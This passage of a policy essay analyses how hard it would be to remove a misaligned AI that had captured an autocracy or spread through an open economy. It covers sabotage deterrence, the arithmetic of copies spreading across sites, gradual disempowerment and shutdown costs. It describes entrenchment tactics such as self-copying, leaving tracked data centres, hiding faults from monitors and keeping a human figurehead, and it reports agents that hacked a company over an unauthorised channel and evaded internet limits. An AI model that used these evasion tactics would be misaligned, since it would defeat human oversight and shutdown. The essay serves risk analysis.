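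Other historians' work suggests Mulder's explanation is incomplete. Gerhard Weinberg, in *The Foreign Policy of Hitler's Germany*, traces Hitler's plans for conquest in eastern Europe to racial beliefs he had set out in the 1920s. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) emphasises Germany's shortage of foreign currency, which would have limited its imports even without the threat of a blockade.

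Japan fits Mulder's argument better, but it had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937, long before the oil embargo. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) finds that officers who had studied Germany's defeat in 1918 wanted an empire that could supply itself. Their war in China then used so much fuel and steel that it made Japan more dependent on American exports. Jonathan Utley's *Going to War with Japan* (1985) argues that Roosevelt had not intended to stop all oil sales, and that officials below him turned a freeze on Japanese assets into a complete embargo.

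These objections mostly concern how much the fear of blockade mattered, and few historians would say it had no effect. Announcing a policy of cutting off any state that an AI captures could therefore lead autocrats who had no misaligned AI to build their own supply chains, for fear of being falsely accused. An AI that later took over one of their states would inherit those supply chains. The policy might still be worth announcing if it also made rulers more careful about which AIs they put in charge of their ministries.

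### If the captured state has nuclear weapons

Russia, China and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and the Gulf monarchies do not. This matters most for the fourth step of the reply to Harari, in which people retake the country. A threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons is fairly believable, because an invasion could threaten the survival of whoever runs the state. It is much less believable that a state would use them over a refused export licence. Western governments have kept sanctions on Russia since 2022 without a nuclear response, and North Korea has been under heavy sanctions for most of its time as a nuclear power.

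A naval blockade, which stops other countries' ships by force, lies between those extremes. North Korea has said it would treat one as an act of war. Refusing to sell to a nuclear-armed state would be fairly low-risk for outsiders, but stopping smuggling through third countries might require measures much closer to war.

Even a small risk of nuclear war would be a strong reason against a blockade in C. If a blockade had a 1% chance of causing a war that killed 50 million people, the expected death toll would be 500,000. Few governments would accept that without very strong evidence that an AI was in charge and that a blockade would remove it.

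An AI might be harder or easier to deter than a human ruler. It has no family or home city to protect, and a copy abroad might survive the war. But until it was self-sufficient, it would need power stations, factories and workers that a nuclear exchange would destroy. Its threat to fight to the end would become more believable once it had machines, protected from attack, that could rebuild the rest. To carry out the threat, it would also need nuclear crews, who are still human, to launch the weapons. They might obey an order from the old ruler that they would refuse from a machine, which gives the AI another reason to keep him in place.

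### Threatening sabotage before an AI takes over

Hendrycks and colleagues propose acting much earlier, under a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system, so they would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing ahead.

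The proposal depends on AI projects remaining easy to see and damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that they are, because leading developers use enormous data centres that are hard to bury and most laboratories have lax security. Protecting the data centres and laboratories would take a government years and slow its research. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to agree on inspections and limits, so that sabotage becomes a last resort.

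In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it isn't clear which improvement should trigger an attack. The attack might fail, and a damaged project could restart elsewhere. The attack might also start a war. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a rival might decide that sabotage is too dangerous to threaten.

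Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would work by disrupting a project in advance, so it needs neither the certain retaliation nor the clear attribution that nuclear deterrence requires. The specific limit they name is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They expect that process to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If it took days, as some critics fear, there might be no time to respond.

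A takeover would be hardest to notice in closed states, which are also among the hardest to threaten accurately, because outsiders have more trouble seeing what is happening inside them. AI Frontiers argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing power than its rivals. Authoritarian governments can also watch their own researchers more closely than democracies can, which makes spies easier to catch.

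*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to break in, and asks whether leaders would order such attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary, and that a few years of it might increase the chance of misalignment.

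Some RAND researchers prefer to make countries more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to deter conflict by strengthening the AI industry and the systems around it, so that nobody expects a decisive gain from moving first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would also help with a cut-off, because a country with reserves of magnets and well-protected power grids could stop trading with a captured state even if that state threatened to retaliate.

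### Why an entrenched AI is harder to threaten

Sabotage threats are more likely to work against a government that is still deciding whether to build something, because it can abandon the project and keep the country. Even that government may not give in. Three RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a government that stops loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. An AI already in power would have even less reason to give in, because it would lose the state and perhaps its own existence.

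The target of a cut-off also changes once training is complete. Before then, the dangerous model does not yet exist, and damage to one large data centre can delay the project. Afterwards, a cut-off has to reach every copy of the model. Barnett explains that developers normally save many versions of a model during training and spread its weights across many machines, and that nobody knows how to prove to another country that all of them are gone. He concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing one.

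Failure also has different consequences once the AI is entrenched. Attackers who fail to sabotage an unfinished project may be able to try again or negotiate with the people running it. But an entrenched AI that survives an attack learns that outsiders know it is there. It then has no reason to keep pretending that humans are in charge, and it can use whatever copies, stockpiles and weapons it has prepared.

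## Would control spread across an open economy be harder to undo?

The last step of the reply to Harari is that an AI with no single centre would be harder to remove than one ruling from a capital. Simple arithmetic seems to support this. Suppose people must disable every site from which an AI operates, and each attempt works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. They then disable all n sites with probability

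0.9ⁿ

which is 0.9 for one site, 0.35 for ten and about 0.00003 for a hundred. An operation that would usually succeed against one headquarters would almost never clear a hundred offices.

But people might not have to clear every site. Although one surviving copy would keep the AI in existence, it couldn't run an economy from one office. On average, ten of the hundred sites would survive the operation, so the result depends on how many the AI needs to stay in control.

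| Sites the AI needs to stay in control, out of 100 | Chance that the operation leaves it with too few |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.998 |

Spreading out protects the AI's existence much better than its power. The danger is that the surviving copies spread again. If people clear 90% of the sites each month, and each surviving copy reaches r new sites before the next attempt, the number of sites changes each month by a factor of

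0.1 × (1 + r)

The number of copies falls only if r, the number of new sites a copy reaches in a month, is below nine. Sending a large model over a fast connection takes a few hours, so a copy could easily reach nine sites in that time if nine machines would accept it. People would have to keep the cleaned machines offline, where their owners couldn't use them, until they had dealt with the others.

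### Shared parts and hubs

The sites in an open economy aren't really independent. They use chips from the same manufacturer, rent space from the same few cloud companies and often run the same model. Suppose there is a probability c that people can stop something every site needs. If that fails, they go from site to site as before, and their overall chance of disabling all of them is

c + (1 − c) × 0.9ⁿ

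If c is 0.3, the chance of disabling all hundred sites is about 30%, more than ten thousand times the earlier figure. Adding another thousand sites would barely change it. This effect, called common-cause failure, can make a hundred sites almost as easy to disable as one.

How fast a cutoff works depends on what the sites share. An embargo on shared chips would take years to weaken a hundred data centres, but withdrawing a rented model can leave every customer without it within hours, as happened with Fable 5. It may therefore be possible to shut down an AI that works in thousands of firms through its provider's data centres, but not if the firms have downloaded the model and run their own copies.

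Failures may also become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, so things can go wrong everywhere at once. Buying from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Wrong answers on a test are very different from misaligned goals, but the result is a reason to doubt that using models from different companies makes a bank and its regulator independent.

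The physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási studied a related weakness in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They removed points from maps of real and simulated networks and measured how well the rest stayed connected. Many real networks have a few hubs with very many links, while most points have only a few. On a map of the internet, removing 2.5% of the points at random left the average distance between the others unchanged, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. Random losses mostly hit points with few links, but someone who knows where the hubs are can do far more damage.

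*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle et al., 2005) argues that this picture doesn't fit the internet's physical equipment. The machines with the most links tend to be at the edges, where they connect large numbers of slow users, so removing them would cut off those users without breaking the core. The number of links is therefore an unreliable guide to which sites matter. For AI, ownership may be a better guide. An order to the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would reach far more compute than raids on thousands of small offices. An AI resisting removal would therefore try to move out of those companies' data centers.

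### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control of an open economy even if no AI tried to seize it. Economies and governments now serve people partly because they depend on human labour, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP and pay for labour is around 60%. If firms replaced their workers with AI, people would lose most of their wages and with them much of their influence over what firms produce.

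Each step towards this would make sense to the firm taking it. A company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. AI systems also have few costs equivalent to the social security contributions and labour law compliance that come with employing people. Once workers expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which gives employers another reason to automate. A company that kept people in charge out of caution would lose business to one that didn't.

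*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In the milder one, people live well from investments or state payments, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become too expensive.

The paper argues that taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Some oil-rich states already work this way, and their rulers can ignore the public more easily than rulers who rely on income tax. Companies can also use their profits to change the rules, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

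The strongest argument that dispersed control would be hard to reverse is that there might be no misaligned system to remove. Every AI could be doing what its owner asked. People who wanted control back would have to change thousands of contracts, laws and habits, and much of the resistance would come from people who profited from those arrangements.

The argument that people would gradually lose control is more convincing than the claim that the loss would be "global and permanent". The paper identifies incentives but doesn't measure how strong they are. A national law requiring every firm to keep people in charge of certain decisions would stop cautious firms from losing out to less cautious domestic rivals, though foreign competitors would still have an advantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that delegating work, even on a large scale, is not yet a permanent loss, because people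 may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

The argument also applies to autocracies. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that competition between states will push all of them towards AI, and that a ruler with automated police would have even less reason to consider his subjects. So although the paper supports the claim that dispersed control is hard to undo, it doesn't show that control of an autocracy would be any easier.

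### The cost of switching it off

Americans spend roughly 2% of their national income on electricity, but a power cut stops far more than 2% of the economy because factories, shops and hospitals can't work without electricity. Switching off AI could become just as disruptive. A bank might spend very little on the model that checks its payments but be unable to open without it.

Something like this happened with ordinary software on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and it took about ten days to get nearly all the affected computers working again. They could do it because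 the fault was simple and the rest of the software was sound, but after shutting down a misaligned AI, people couldn't just switch the same system back on.

The condition for a cut-off, p × B > C, also applies to a shutdown at home. If dependence on the AI raises the cost of a shutdown from a tenth of the harm prevented to half of it, a government needs to be more than 50% sure that the AI is misaligned, instead of more than 10%. Clear evidence might come only after the AI had become harder to remove.

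An embargo on a captured autocracy mostly hurts that country's population, whereas the leaders of an open economy would be cutting off their own voters. This makes the embargo easier to start, but it does not make it more morally justified.

Barnett expects public support for AI to be another obstacle to restricting it. People may have AI companions, patients may owe their treatment to AI research, and investors will have built data centres expecting progress to continue. AI companies will probably lobby against restrictions, possibly with help from their own systems. He recommends letting people keep using existing models that are safe, so that they give up less under restrictions.

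The same idea would help with a shutdown. If a hospital kept an older model that it trusted and tested regularly, it could switch to that model instead of going back to paper. That would make the shutdown much less disruptive, provided the older model was safe and the misaligned one had not tampered with it.

### Who would be left to help?

A captured autocracy would face other countries with working banks, armies and chip factories. If the same AI had spread through the American economy, it would probably also be in use in Europe, Japan and Taiwan, because these countries use many of the same products. The governments that could organise an embargo might be relying on that AI for advice about it.

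Taiwan could still stop sending chips to the United States, but most of the world's AI compute is already there, so the AI would have a large stock to use. China is the power most likely to be unaffected, because it has its own models and increasingly its own chips. It could withhold rare earths and magnets again. But Americans would probably see that as an attack, and China might prefer to take advantage of its rival's trouble. Countries that use very little AI would be safe from the AI's control, but they would have little to withhold.

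Some of the help could come from inside the country. An open economy might contain companies that use a different model, or a regional government that still does most of its work without AI. These could supply staff and working systems, but they would be less likely to exist if competition had pushed everyone towards the same few products.

### Which losses of control are reversible?

Barnett rates fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. This differs from an AI takeover, since a government may be unable to stop new models while people still run the country. But many of the obstacles would be the same.

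| Rating | What governments lose control through |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Tampering with the monitoring of chips; the influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; a lack of deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
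| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods of building or running AI; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can keep itself running |

The reversible losses mostly depend on decisions people can change. If a government no longer trusts the devices that monitor its rivals' chips, the rivals can switch the chips off and let inspectors check that they are off. States that refuse inspections may agree later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they opened nuclear sites to each other under the START treaties.

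Most of the cases that are difficult to reverse involve things that have already spread. Barnett thinks that governments could recover chips from hidden facilities if they had enough political support, but that widespread ownership of chips might be effectively irreversible. After a war between the United States and China, the two governments would have to rebuild trust before they could agree on limits.

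The changes that are almost impossible to undo involve knowledge or software, which are easy to copy. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm or prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone.

These are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, and he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. He also says that nobody knows where the points of no return are. His reasons still help with the comparison. He puts dependence and widely scattered chips, the typical problems of an open economy, in the difficult group. The worst problems come from copying, so an autocracy would face them too if its AI had placed copies abroad.

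He recommends concentrating at least the hardware. He wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage these buyers to rent computing power from large, easily tracked data centres. Thousands of companies could then use AI while a few data centres held most of the chips. This would preserve much of an open economy's variety while still letting people switch off the data centres. But the few companies running them would have even more influence.

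### Emergency measures against a worldwide AI

If a hostile AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three that the United States might be able to use quickly, alone and with worldwide effect.

| Measure | Would it work? | Side effects |
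|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Very uncertain, because buildings and modern electronics offer some protection; a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions | Severe damage to power and communications; other nuclear powers might think they were under attack |
| Shutting down the internet | Very difficult, because the internet has few central points and many key operators are abroad; a capable AI might find other routes | Disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the military |
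| Specialised AI that occupies the rogue system's computers or deletes it | Speculative, and of unknown use against a sophisticated opponent | The specialised AI could itself escape control |

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and coordinate that work without the internet. An electromagnetic pulse could leave people worse off than the AI if the AI had protected its own machines or kept backups. Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most.

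He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he notes that they would probably be better than a pulse when people can identify specific targets. This supports the reply to Harari in one respect, because opponents of an AI confined to a few known sites in one country would still have local options. If the AI had spread everywhere, they might have only the three options in the table.

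The comparison is limited because Vermeer considers an extreme case, in which an AI has worked its way into key systems, can survive without human maintenance and threatens people on a large scale. An AI used only in the accounts departments of ten thousand law-abiding companies would also be dispersed, but a regulator could order the companies to stop using it.

Preparation could also keep a smaller incident from reaching that stage. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that governments help protect model weights from theft. Both would be much more useful before copies spread than afterwards.

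### Rivals, courts and reporters

An open economy has several advantages that the site-count example leaves out. The same dispersal that gives the AI many places to operate also gives people many chances to notice it. If k independent observers each have a probability q of spotting a problem, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If fifty inspectors each have a 5% chance of finding a fault in the AI and work independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will find it. In an open economy, these inspectors might be auditors, customers, academics, journalists or a rival company eager to publish the fault. In a closed autocracy, the ruler can stop most of these people from looking or from publishing what they find.

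The 92% figure assumes that the observers are independent. If all fifty used the same AI to search for problems, and that AI was hiding those problems, the chance that anyone would notice could be close to the original 5%. Even if one person did notice, others would have to believe the warning before it had any effect.

Open economies also have ways to act on a warning. A court can order a company to stop using a product or hand over its records, and insurers can refuse to cover it. A bank that distrusts its model can switch to another supplier's while other banks wait to see what happens. Switching one firm at a time is much less frightening than shutting down everything at once, and an early mistake affects only that firm. An autocracy that has put one AI in charge of every ministry may have no second system to switch to.

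These institutions can also slow a shutdown, and even the brief Fable 5 suspension drew a lawsuit. The right to challenge a bad order is valuable, but a misaligned AI could benefit from the delay that challenges cause. This could happen without any corruption of the courts if thousands of honest customers had good reasons to ask for an exemption.

Much of the AI in an open economy is physically more concentrated than its users. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. People know where these data centres are and could cut most of the AI's capacity by closing them.

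But the remaining chips could still run many copies of the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that one million AI chips were outside the large data centres. At sixteen chips per copy, they could run more than 60,000 copies. That might be far too few to do an economy's work, but more than enough for the AI to survive and spread again.

### The Hugging Face incident

Events in the summer of 2026 give limited evidence about detecting and stopping AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. From 11 to 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised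 message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A state agency in a closed autocracy might never have announced such an attack.

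Even in an open economy, outside observers don't always notice incidents quickly. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

The incident is also evidence on whether many copies of an AI can act together without central direction. The agents cooperated through a channel nobody had planned for them. But around 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack, so the copies of an AI may not all act together.

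Both developers then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

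OpenAI's first pause didn't solve the problem. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Later that month, the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

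So developers can stop valuable work when they are worried enough, even with rivals close behind. But they controlled the computers the systems ran on, the agents weren't trying to keep control of an economy, and the pauses mostly delayed future products. Removing a system that hospitals and banks needed every day would be much harder, and nobody has tried it.

### The two cases side by side

| | Closed autocracy | Open economy |
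|---|---|---|
| Detection | Few independent observers, and the ruler can silence them | Many observers, but some may rely on the same AI |
| Shutdown | Few main sites, but soldiers or machines guard them | Courts can reach the large data centres; small copies are hard to find |
| Cost of shutdown | Falls mostly on the captured population | Falls on the voters and companies who must accept it |
| Outside help | Available if other countries are still free of the AI | Scarce if the same AI runs in friendly countries |
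| Recovery | Foreign engineers can help, but local institutions may be weak | Courts, companies and rival systems may still work |

The open economy has the advantage in detection and probably in recovery, while the autocracy has the advantage in outside help. It is unclear where the AI would be easier to shut down. In the autocracy, people know where the main data centres are but may have to fight to reach them. In the open economy, the police can enter most of the large ones with a court order, but they can't be sure they have found every copy of the AI.

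Control spread across an open economy would become harder to undo over time. In the first few years, companies could each replace a misaligned AI with people who had recently done the work themselves, but those people would gradually retire. If a profession stopped training newcomers, and its members' ages were spread evenly over forty-year careers, a quarter of them would have retired after ten years and half after twenty. Those who remained would be out of practice well before the twenty years were up.

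An autocracy would lose its skilled workers in the same way, but it could bring in foreign engineers if other countries had kept theirs. Countries that had all automated together would not have that option. An open economy could therefore be much easier to repair than a captured autocracy if people caught the problem early, but much harder if they took twenty years to catch it.

Regular practice would slow the loss of skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Governments could require banks, hospitals and power companies to work without AI for a few days each year. The rule would have to cover every company, because the drills would cost money and companies that skipped them would gain an advantage.
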